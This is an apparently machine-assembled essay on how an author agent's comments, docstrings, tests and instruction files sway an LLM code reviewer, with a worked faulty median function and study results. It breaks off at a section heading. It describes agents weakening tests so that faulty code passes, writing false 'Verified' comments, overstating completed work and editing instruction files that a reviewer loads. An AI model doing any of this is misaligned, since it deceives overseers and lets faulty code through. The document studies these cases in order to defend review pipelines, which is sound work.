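# How an author's comments, docstrings and tests influence a model reviewer, and how to limit it

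## What the reviewer still learns from the author when the history is withheld

In code review, someone other than the author checks a change to a program for faults before it goes into use. Language models can now fill both roles. One AI agent, the author, writes the code, and a second model, the reviewer, decides whether to approve it. The author's *submission* consists of the code with its comments, tests and configuration files, plus any description of the change. The reviewer judges the submission against the *specification*, a statement of what the code must do, which someone else supplies.

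Teams that run such reviews can put an *information barrier* between the two models, a rule that keeps the author's history, reasoning and opinions from the reviewer. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, recommends a reviewer that starts in a fresh context and sees only the change and the criteria for judging it. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares such barriers to double-blind peer review and to the walls banks put between their advisory and trading divisions. Those arrangements depend on people complying with them, but an operator of software agents can enforce the barrier with access restrictions that prevent the reviewer from opening the author's conversation.

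### Why a review hides the history

A coding agent's history contains the user's instructions, the agent's plans, its abandoned attempts and its explanations of why the last attempt is right. A reviewer who reads all this may start from the author's conclusions. The clearest measurements come from models that review their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and then rate how correct the patches were, in either the same conversation or a new one. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Sharing the conversation raised the ratings of bad patches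 most. In a related test on insecure patches, the effect came from the patch appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and telling the model that it was the author made little difference.

It is less certain whether a fresh conversation also catches more faults. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 short pieces of work (Python functions, technical documents and presentation scripts) and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh session could be due to chance. The sessions also differed in language, with the model reviewing in English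 in the fresh session and in Korean in the original one. These results suggest that a fresh session is better than a second review in the original session, but they don't establish that it is better than a single review there.

Software engineers have long pursued the same goal through independent verification and validation. The US National Academies describe independence as the checking team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. The IEEE 1012 standard divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence: the checkers form their own view of the problem, answer to a different management, and do not depend on the developers for money. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) applies these categories to agents. A technically independent reviewer does not share the author's conversation, rationale or artifacts, and may be a different model. Managerial independence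 means that the author's own process must not start, configure or stop the reviewer. The paper replaces financial independence with a condition on incentives, that the reviewer gains nothing when the author succeeds. An information barrier helps only with technical independence.

Withholding the history can also hide clues to faults. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model review 339 agent-written implementations with and without the record of how the author made them. On average, the reviewer raised 23.0% of 882 known concerns without the record and 25.9% with the full record. The share rose to 30.4% when the reviewer first turned the record into a list of questions to check. In one case, the author had written in passing that a new conversion path would still respect users' custom settings, and the reviewer tested that claim and found it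 false.

Two features of the design limit how far this result applies to a barrier. The reviewers without the record also had no task description, whereas a reviewer behind a well-built barrier has a specification. This probably explains only part of the gain, since nearly all the questions on the lists drew on events beyond the user's request. Luo and colleagues also did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, so while their study is good evidence that hiding the history can make a reviewer miss real faults, it does not show how often the history leads a reviewer to object to sound code.

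### The statements that travel with the code

The barrier keeps the author's conversation from the reviewer, but the reviewer must still read the submission to judge the code. In it, authors explain in comments what a line does, choose names that describe what a value is, and decide in tests which results count as right. Here, *author framing* means anything in the submission that conveys the author's view of what the code does or how good it is. For example, an agent that ends its conversation with "all edge cases handled" can put the same words in a comment, where the reviewer will see them.

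Sion and April describe how an author's misreading of the specification can carry into both the code and the tests, which then agree with each other but are both wrong. A second agent helps only if it does not pick up the same misreading from the code, the rationale or the tests. A reviewer of finished code is therefore never fully independent in the strict technical sense, because the code is itself one of the author's artifacts.

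One experiment offers weak evidence that even plain code can lead a reader to accept the author's choice on a question the specification leaves open. Five points of a specification were deliberately left open, and agents wrote tests for the program. Agents that started from the specification alone raised two of those points in most runs. Agents of the same model that had the code from the start never raised any. The sample is small (five runs on one service), and a model from another provider missed the points even when it began without the code. Still, a program always does something in the unclear cases, and a reader who sees what it does may not notice that the specification left the matter open.

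Unlike the code itself, comments and names can convey the author's assurance that the code is good. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that self-affirming comments and longer variable names tend to push model judges towards a favourable verdict.

The specification is then the only text in the review that the author did not write, and the author must not be able to change it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system that freezes each specification after a human has checked its intent and other agents have searched it for counterexamples. A software hook then blocks the implementing agents from editing the file, though an agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the conflict with evidence. Without this kind of protection, an author could change the specification to match the code, and the reviewer would have nothing independent to compare the code with.

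### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A reviewer who must approve or reject can make two mistakes. A *false acceptance* is the approval of code that is wrong, and a *false rejection* is the rejection of code that is right. Each has its own rate:

- false acceptance rate = wrong programs approved ÷ all wrong programs
- false rejection rate = right programs rejected ÷ all right programs

Measuring both false acceptances and false rejections takes a set of programs whose correctness is already known. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, built one from three collections of programming tasks by pairing a correct and a faulty solution for each task. They asked models whether each solution met its requirement. On the largest collection, GPT-4o, now an old model, approved 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones when asked for only a yes or no. When it also had to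 explain its answer, it approved no faulty programs but rejected 451 correct ones. Someone who counted only false acceptances would call the second prompt a complete success. Newer models will have different error rates, but any reviewer can avoid false acceptances by rejecting every program.

A single accuracy figure can hide a shift toward leniency. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. When they kept each answer fixed but added a plausible explanation for it, the judges rejected about 29% of wrong answers instead of 42%, and about 12% of right answers instead of 23%. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The sizes of these effects do not carry over to code review, but a comment that praises the code is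 also a plausible case for accepting it, and could make a reviewer more lenient with both good and bad programs.

An information barrier can also change both rates. It may prevent a false acceptance by keeping out a false assurance, but it may also keep out a true explanation of why an odd-looking line is right, and the reviewer may then reject a sound program. Independent checking led to false rejections in Sion and April's study, where every finished program was correct. Independent agents wrote tests from the specification and then from the code, and a rule that blocked release on any failed test stopped 14 of 15 programs. Many of the failures came from a defect in the software that ran the tests. After that defect was repaired, the rule still stopped 8 programs, while the authors' own tests stopped none. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some,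 even in sound work.

### A median function with two faults

A small program shows how author framing can work on a reviewer. Its specification has three clauses. The function `median(values)` returns the middle value of a list of numbers. For a list of even length it returns the mean of the two middle values. For an empty list it raises a `ValueError`, one of Python's standard error types. The author submits this:

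```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of values.

    For even lengths, returns the upper middle value, as specified.
    """
    # Verified: handles all edge cases
    checked = sorted(values)
    return checked[len(checked) // 2]
```

Two tests come with it, written for the testing tool pytest:

```python
def test_even_length():
    assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3

def test_empty_list():
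    with pytest.raises(Exception):
        median([])
```

The author edited both tests before submitting. The first used to expect 2.5, and the second used to accept only a `ValueError` but now accepts any exception. A reviewer who receives only the finished files can't see either edit, because the earlier versions are in the history.

The text in triple quotes is a *docstring*, a description at the head of a function that the running program can read. The reviewer's job is to compare the code with the specification, but comparing it with the docstring is easier, and the code does return the upper middle value, as the docstring describes. The words "as specified" suggest that someone has already checked the docstring against the specification. A reviewer who accepts those words ends up checking the code against the author's paraphrase instead of the specification itself.

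The comment "Verified: handles all edge cases" concerns the other fault. It reports a check but doesn't include the input, the result or the name of the person who did it. A reviewer who believes the comment may skip the empty list, the only edge case named in the specification.

The variable name `checked` is easier to overlook. The line that assigns it only sorts the values, and nothing else in the function checks them. But in the last line, `checked[len(checked) // 2]` looks like a lookup in data that has already been validated, and a reviewer who reads it that way has little reason to ask what happens when the length is zero. Deleting the comment and the docstring would not remove this hint.

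A *test oracle* is the part of a test that decides whether it passes. Here the oracles are the expected value 3 and the expected `Exception`. Both tests are now *weakened tests*, meaning that they accept behaviour they used to reject. A reviewer who runs them gets two passes, where the original versions would both have failed. The code, the docstring and the first test all give 3 as the answer for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, but they are not independent confirmations because one author wrote all three.

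Without the framing, little remains to read:

```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

One input for each clause of the specification is enough to find both faults.

| Clause | Input | Specification requires | Code gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd length | `[3, 1, 2]` | 2 | 2 |
| Even length | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | 2.5 | 3 |
| Empty list | `[]` | `ValueError` | `IndexError` |

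For four values, `len(s) // 2` is 2. Python counts positions from zero, so position 2 holds the third value, which is 3. The code never computes a mean. For an empty list, the position is 0, which holds no value, so Python raises an `IndexError` rather than the type of error the specification requires. The reviewer needs to choose the even-length input with some care, because `[1, 2, 2, 3]` gives 2 under either rule and would hide the fault.

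A correct version of the function makes the opposite mistake possible:

```python
def median(values):
    if len(values) == 0:
        raise ValueError("empty list")
    s = sorted(values)
    mid = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[mid]
    return (s[mid - 1] + s[mid]) / 2
```

A reviewer might reject this version because it doesn't handle text or missing values, which the specification never mentions. Jin and Chen attributed 14% of the false rejections they classified to such invented requirements. The author's edited test can also cause a false rejection. The correct function returns 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, but the test requires 3, so a reviewer who trusts the test will reject the correct function.

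## Finding and sorting the author's claims in a submission

Anyone who wants to limit author framing first needs a list of it. In the median example, the framing is in a docstring, a comment, a variable name and two tests. In a real submission it is spread over many files, and searching only for comment markers would miss much of it.

### Making the list

| Where the author can make a claim | How to collect it in a Python project |
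|---|---|
| Comments | Run the standard `tokenize` module, which does not mistake a `#` inside a string for a comment |
| Docstrings | Parse each file with the standard `ast` module |
| Names of functions, classes, variables and files | List them from the same parse |
| Test names, expected values, reasons for skipping a test | Read every changed test file in full |
| Log and error messages | List the text passed to logging calls and exceptions |
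| README files, changelogs and other documents | List every changed file that is not code |
| Change descriptions, commit messages, branch names | Export them from the version-control system |
| Suppressed warnings and the reasons given | Search for markers such as `noqa`, `type: ignore` and `nosec` |
| Instruction files and working notes for agents | Search for `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, plans and progress logs |

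The files in the last row are easy to forget because they exist only for agents. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, counted 3,033 times that an agent searched for, read or wrote documentation in 557 real coding sessions. Instruction files, which tell agents how to work in a project, accounted for 35.4% of these, agents' own working notes for 25.1%, and API reference documentation for 1.3%.

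An instruction file can also act as an order to the reviewer. Many agent tools load it when a session starts, so an author who edits it may be instructing the reviewer. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on 40 small projects whose instruction file asked for one convention while all the existing code used another, and found that the file overrode the code. Those agents were writing code, but a reviewer that runs in the same tool loads the same file.

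Comments need a second check for details about the history of the author's work. The codebook in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) lists comments that describe what changed instead of why as one kind of unneeded text that agents add to their patches. A comment such as "Fixed: now handles empty lists" reveals part of that history to the reviewer despite the information barrier.

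Each entry in the list should hold a single claim, with its location and exact words. One docstring can contain several claims that need different treatment.

### Five things a claim can do

The treatment depends on what the claim does in the review, and five classes cover most cases:

- *Praise* gives a verdict on the code without saying what it does for any particular input: "robust", "production-ready", "verified".
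- *A restated requirement* says what the code is supposed to do.
- *A description of behaviour* says what the code does, whether or not it should.
- *A needed fact* tells the reviewer something about the world outside the code, such as a hardware limit or a quirk of another company's API.
- *An item that affects execution or tooling* changes what the program, its tests or its checking tools do.

It is best to ask first whether execution or tooling depends on an item, because deleting it could then break something. Some comments are commands, such as `# nosec`, which makes Bandit, a security scanner for Python, ignore a line. In `# nosec: input already sanitised`, the author has added a claim to the command, so the comment needs two entries. The command stays in the code that the tools run on, though someone should check what Bandit reports without it. The claim that the input is sanitised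 describes behaviour, which the reviewer can check. Docstrings can also affect execution, since Python's doctest module runs the examples inside them as tests. Error messages can too, if other code compares their text.

Some of the author's text should be kept because it contains facts the reviewer needs and can't get from the code. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) asked a small model to extend an access-control program, with and without a written description. The existing code returned the first matching rule. Only the description said that rules have priorities and that a "deny" beats an "allow" of equal priority. The model failed all three attempts on each of three codebases without the description and succeeded every time with it. Descriptions that only restated readable code made no difference.

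The same example shows that a needed fact can be hard to tell from a restated requirement. If the specification already contains the priority rule, repeating it in the description adds nothing and can only introduce errors. If the specification lacks the rule, the reviewer needs it, but the author's statement is not enough to establish it. Whoever sorts the claims therefore has to check them against the specification, and should send any supposed fact that would change what counts as correct to the specification's owner.

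### Why a restated requirement is worse than praise

Praise can make a reviewer careless, but it doesn't change the standard the reviewer applies. A reviewer who ignores "Verified: handles all edge cases" and tests the empty list will still find the fault. A false restatement of the requirements, such as the docstring's "as specified", replaces that standard, so extra care doesn't help. A reviewer who has accepted it can test the median function on a hundred even-length lists, get the expected answer every time and become more confident in the wrong verdict.

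There is some evidence that models follow the content of a comment even when it conflicts with their task. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed comments by stronger models at the start of four small models' answers to programming problems. Comments from a correct solution raised the share of problems solved by 17.2 percentage points on average. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points, even though the prompt still contained the right problem statement. Random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9 points. Small errors also mattered. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of a set of problems with no added comments, 70.8% with correct comments from one of the stronger models, and 48.2% after one step in each of those comments was made wrong.

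These numbers come from code generation and can't be carried over to review. The comments were part of the model's own answer, and it may rely on them more than it would on someone else's. The numbers do suggest that a plausible, specific but wrong statement of the task is a greater concern than an adjective.

### The median submission, sorted

| Item | What it does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
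| Names `median` and `values` | Affect execution: callers use them | Keep, since the specification gives both |
| "Return the median of values" | Restates a requirement, correctly | Withhold; the specification covers it |
| "For even lengths, returns the upper middle value" | Describes behaviour, correctly | Withhold, then check by running the code |
| "as specified" | Turns that description into a restated requirement, falsely | Withhold and compare with the specification |
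| "Verified: handles all edge cases" | Praises the code | Delete |
| Name `checked` | Describes behaviour, falsely | Replace with a neutral name such as `s` |
| Names `test_even_length` and `test_empty_list` | Affect tooling: pytest finds tests by the prefix | Keep |
| Expected value `3` | Affects execution and restates a requirement, falsely | Work out the value from the specification: 2.5 |
| Expected `Exception` | Affects execution and restates a requirement too loosely | Require `ValueError` |

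The phrase "as specified" has its own row because it misleads the reviewer most. Without it, the docstring accurately describes a faulty function and might help a reviewer who compares it with the specification. The variable name is in the table because models, like people, infer meaning from names.

Nothing in this submission supplies a needed fact. Suppose the author had added the comment, "The billing system accepts only values that occur in the list." If true, that would explain why the function avoids taking a mean. But the code would still violate the specification, so the comment would be a reason to ask the specification's owner about changing it, not to approve the function as it stands.

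### How often agents' descriptions are false

The largest body of evidence concerns pull requests, proposals to merge a change into a project, each with a title and a description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests written by five AI coding agents. They classed 406 (1.7%) as having a title and description highly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

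A formula made these classifications. It gives each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part checks whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. The file-type part checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, are among those changed, and the task-type part checks whether its wording fits the labelled kind of task. A score below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent. A description that fails completely on file types always falls below that threshold, because the other two parts add up to at most 0.6. A description that fails completely on only one of the other parts can still score up to 0.7. No part of the formula checks whether a statement about the program's logic is true, so a pull request that repeated the median docstring and mentioned its two tests could score well.

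Gong and colleagues compared the formula with their own reading of 600 pull requests. Its precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 0.548, so it missed almost half of the descriptions that the researchers judged misaligned. Correcting the 406 flagged pull requests for both errors gives about 550, or 2.4%. This figure is only illustrative, because the researchers balanced the 600 across agents, tasks and scores instead of drawing them at random, and used labelled data to choose the threshold. They also counted partly misaligned descriptions as aligned. The 1.7% is therefore best read as a rough count of glaring mismatches. An alternative method based on text embeddings flagged 60% of all pull requests, with a precision of 0.083.

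Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or fully misaligned descriptions by hand. The most common type, at 45.4%, claimed changes that the author never made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Some of the false claims may describe work that an agent planned but never finished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and work-in-progress markers. Human maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, which suggests that many of these mismatches were easy to spot or came with unusable code.

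Two studies compared agents' descriptions of code changes with human ones, but they measured similarity of text, which doesn't show whether a description is correct. For example, "returns the upper middle value" and "returns the mean of the middle values" are very similar sentences, but only one describes the submitted function. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that the descriptions of merged agent pull requests resembled their code changes slightly more closely than human ones did. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents scored higher than humans on messages for single commits (a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68) and slightly lower on summaries of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88).

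Researchers who check individual claims find many more false ones. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from agents to their users with logs of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. This figure is higher than 1.7% because one bad claim is enough to count a report, people checked the claims against the evidence, and a report covers actions as well as code. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. False claims were often based on real work. One agent cut a code checker's output down to a line showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. A comment that says "Verified"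 may likewise be based on a real but incomplete check.

Such claims are hard for a reviewer behind an information barrier to judge, because the evidence is in the history. The operator can check them separately. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that reads the report along with the logs. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, with a precision of 91%.

Claims of success need this check more than admissions of partial work or failure do. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure conflicted with the logs. The sample is small, but it supports giving the reviewer comments like "TODO: empty list not handled" as leads.

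The trend in how accurately agents report their own work is unclear. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or objected to an agent, and 22.58% involved inaccurate reports of its own work. That share rose up to April 2026, while the overall rate of developer corrections and objections fell. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on tasks with shortcuts that looked like finished work, and in 12 runs most never reported a shortcut as a finished job.

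### The missing figure for comments and docstrings

These rates all describe text that accompanies the code. There seems to be no comparable study of the comments and docstrings that agents write inside their code. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 63.2% of 29,669 agent pull requests changed code without changing any documentation file, but their method does not cover comments or docstrings, which they leave to future work. Gao and Chen's method does not cover docstrings either.

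The closest data come from an older study, *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024), in which three models described 180 existing Java methods and the researchers checked all 540 comments by hand. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and at least half of StarCoder's. One comment described an exception for an invalid input where the code plainly returned a "not a number" value. These models were describing other people's code, and current models are far stronger. An agent commenting on a function it has just written also has information about what the function was meant to do. This may make its comments more accurate, or may lead it to describe the intended behavior instead of the actual behavior.

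*Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) reports a much lower figure. An automatic classifier flagged at most 4% of comments from six models as inconsistent with the code, against 15.05% of human ones. But Kang and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a comment's accuracy and any of the nine automatic measures they tried, including four consistency detectors. Running the code worked better. They had a model write tests from each comment, and the tests passed more often when the comment described the code's behaviour accurately.

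An operator who wants to know how often their own agents write false comments will have to check a sample by hand. *CCISolver* (2025), a system for finding and repairing inconsistent comments, has a usable rule that counts a comment as false only if it contradicts the code's return type, signature or logic, and ignores typos and vagueness. For review, the operator also has to compare the sampled comments with the specification, because a comment can agree with code that is wrong, as the median docstring's sentence about even lengths does.

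## How far comments and docstrings move a reviewer's verdict

A false comment does harm only if the reviewer's verdict depends on it. To test this, researchers keep the code fixed, change the text around it and compare the verdicts. Their results conflict. In one experiment, two words of praise raised a model's approval rate for faulty programs by 12 percentage points. In another, elaborate false assurances of safety made almost no difference.

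### One comment at a time

The fullest test of single comments is *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, which first appeared in 2025 and then in the Findings of EACL in March 2026. The researchers used 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginner contests on AtCoder, a competitive programming site. The programs covered 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one right and one wrong solution per problem. The wrong ones ran but gave wrong output. The researchers deleted the programmers' own comments, then inserted one kind of comment at a time. A model judge received the problem statement and the program, reasoned step by step, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

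GPT-4o gave these results on the Python programs:

| Comment inserted | Right programs approved | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Claim that an expert wrote the code | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Claim that a beginner wrote the code | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| False description of the task | 60.5% | 82.5% |

Praise raised the false acceptance rate from 36.9% to 49.0% and lowered the false rejection rate from 15.3% to 7.8%. A false description of the task lowered the false acceptance rate to 17.5% and raised the false rejection rate to 39.5%.

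The judge rejects more wrong programs when they come with a false description, but this doesn't show that it reviews them better. In one case that the paper prints in full, the judge copied the false description into its reasoning and used it to reject a correct program. A judge that does the same with a wrong program will reach the right verdict without having found the fault. In the cases with praise, by contrast, the judge's reasoning was sound, but it approved the wrong program anyway.

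The false descriptions contradicted the code, so the judge tended to reject it. The median docstring matches its faulty code, so it should push the judge towards approval, but the experiment didn't include faulty code with a matching description.

Claims of expertise had a surprisingly weak effect, given that those comments also promised that the code was right. They were whole sentences, while the more effective praise was only two words, so length can't explain the difference. The praise may have had more effect because it used "correct", the word the judge had to write as its verdict. If so, part of the effect comes from that word and would shrink if the comment said "Verified: handles all edge cases" instead. Repeating the experiment with other verdict words would settle this, but nobody seems to have done so.

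Other models' verdicts changed more than GPT-4o's. With "correct code" at the top of the program, Llama-3.1-70B approved 83.3% of the correct Python programs, up from 49.0%, and rejected 58.1% of the incorrect ones, down from 83.5%. CodeLlama-34B, a model specialised for code, approved every correct program and about 98% of the incorrect ones. Larger size did not protect a model, since false descriptions changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1, averaged over the languages and over correct and incorrect programs. The programming language made little difference.

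### What reaches production

An operator cares less about these rates than about how much faulty code gets through, which also depends on how many submissions are faulty. The table below applies GPT-4o's Python rates to 1,000 submissions, assuming that 200 (20%) are wrong. The paper doesn't contain this calculation.

| Comment on every submission | Right programs approved | Wrong programs approved | Wrong share of approvals |
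|---|---|---|---|
| None | 678 | 74 | 9.8% |
| "correct code" | 738 | 98 | 11.7% |
| False description of the task | 484 | 35 | 6.7% |

With praise, the judge approves a third more incorrect programs. The share of approved programs that are incorrect rises by only two percentage points, because the judge also approves 60 more correct ones. False descriptions lower that share, but the judge then rejects 316 correct programs instead of 122.

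The calculation assumes that every author adds the same comment. If only the authors of wrong programs praised their work, the wrong share would be 12.6%.

### Leniency and confusion

A comment can cause more false acceptances by making the reviewer more willing to approve any code, or by making it worse at telling right code from wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these two effects.

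Imagine that the reviewer gives every program a score for how right it looks and approves those above a threshold. Right programs score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. If both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, two rates are enough to calculate it:

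d′ = z(share of right programs approved) − z(share of wrong programs approved)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, is

c = −½ × [z(share of right programs approved) + z(share of wrong programs approved)]

and a lower c means a more lenient reviewer. For GPT-4o without comments, d′ = 1.02 − (−0.33), or about 1.36. With "correct code" it is 1.42 − (−0.03), or about 1.44. Sensitivity has hardly changed, while the threshold has dropped from −0.34 to −0.70.

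The same calculation for all six general-purpose judges, again on the Python programs, gives similar results. These figures are derived from the paper's percentages and don't appear in the paper itself.

| Judge (version) | d′, no comment | d′, "correct code" | d′, false description | Threshold, no comment | Threshold, "correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.20 | −0.34 | −0.70 |
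| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 1.26 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.25 | −0.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025) | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.21 | −0.24 | −0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (July 2024) | 0.95 | 1.17 | 0.79 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.40 | 0.33 |

Praise lowered every judge's threshold and left sensitivity (d′) roughly unchanged, so it mainly makes a reviewer lenient. False descriptions of the task raised the threshold, but they also lowered d′ in five of the six judges. With 200 programs of each kind, any single change of 0.1 or 0.2 could be due to chance. The drop in five of six judges is only weak evidence that false descriptions also confuse the judge.

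The two problems need different remedies. An operator can offset leniency by demanding more before approval, but a stricter threshold doesn't help if the reviewer can no longer tell right programs from wrong ones. Overall accuracy hides both problems, as it did for the judges of image questions. With equal numbers of right and wrong programs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 71.6% with praise and 71.5% with a false description, even though the two had opposite effects.

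Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) also found shifts in leniency in security review. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, they gave eight models the same code with different information around it, such as the author's reputation, the wording of the task or an earlier verdict. All eight models changed some verdicts. Detection of real vulnerabilities and false alarms on safe code changed by nearly equal amounts, while precision stayed almost flat. Alarming context made models more likely to call code vulnerable, but those that switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" often couldn't identify the actual flaw.

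A specific false claim may do more harm. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), models audited vulnerable and repaired versions of real C and C++ functions, alongside notes from a program-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these lowered vulnerability detection by 11 points for DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven further models. Other notes falsely stated that a check was missing from a repaired function. These never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models searched the code for the check and found it.

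If notes only moved the threshold, false assurances and false alarms should shift verdicts about equally. But Liu and Gao measured a difference of 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24) in a replication on the seven further models, plausibly because a false alarm sends the reviewer to a particular place in the code, while a false assurance removes the reason to look there. If so, a comment on the median function such as "callers never pass an empty list" would be more dangerous than "robust". But the notes came from a tool, and a model may trust a tool more than it trusts the author.

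### Confident tone and long explanations

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested how confidence and length affect judges that had to pick the better of two answers, one right and one wrong. Its overview of the design describes assertive comments and long self-justifying notes, but the printed prompts convey these cues through a one-line note to the judge. The note said that the first answer was confident in tone and the second hesitant, or that the first was long and detailed and the second concise. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a label, which is weaker evidence about comments inside the code than a direct test of such comments would be.

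The table shows how often each judge chose the first answer on the code-generation problems. The column for wrong answers is 100% minus the accuracy the paper reports.

| Judge | Description of first answer | Chosen when right | Chosen when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (2024) | None | 61.0% | 55.7% |
| | Confident | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| | Long | 30.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | None | 67.5% | 24.6% |
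| | Confident | 76.4% | 33.2% |
| | Long | 57.6% | 19.8% |
| GPT (version not given) | None | 80.0% | not reported |
| | Confident | 88.9% | not reported |
| | Long | 70.0% | not reported |

All three judges favoured the answer with the confident label and avoided the one with the long label. For Qwen3-4B, this was again mostly a change in how often it chose the first answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones even without a label, and it nearly always followed the label when there was one. Both models are very small, and Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 49% of these pairs.

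A judge that penalizes an answer when a note says it is long may not penalize a submission that is actually long. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient when the researchers padded Python programs with functions that the programs never called. With eight such functions, it rejected 46.7% of wrong programs, down from 63.5%.

Zhao and colleagues also ran each case twice. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached the same verdict both times on 58.6% of the code-generation pairs when there was no label, and on 86.1% when there was a confident label. Someone who reruns a review to check it could mistake that agreement for reliability, when it comes from the judge repeating the same bias.

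### Misreading what the code does

To check code against a specification without running it, a reviewer has to work out what the code returns. In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how comments interfere with that step. They gave 17 models short Python programs, each with an input, and asked for the output. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 used synthetic programs and 479 used solutions submitted to LeetCode, a programming site. The researchers then added comments that contradicted the code, or a plausible but false hint about the result.

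When the models answered directly, contradictory comments lowered their accuracy by 13.5 points on average, and false hints lowered it by 11.1. The hints had a larger effect on the LeetCode programs (17.8 points) than on the synthetic ones (7.1). Misleading messages in print statements also lowered accuracy, by 13.3 points, which is a reason to include log messages in the list of an author's claims.

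Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average relative loss caused by contradictory comments from 24% to 15%, and the loss caused by false hints from 20% to 6%. Models trained to reason at length mostly did better still. On the LeetCode programs, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about one point or less to false hints, but OpenAI's o3-mini lost 19.6 points at its low reasoning setting and 28.4 at its high one. More reasoning therefore doesn't always protect a model against a plausible false claim.

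The 17 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the three reasoning models from early 2025. The task is also narrower than review, because the model has no specification and approves nothing. Even so, the results show how a comment could reduce sensitivity. If it leads a reviewer to predict the wrong output, the reviewer will compare that wrong value with the specification.

### The study that found almost nothing

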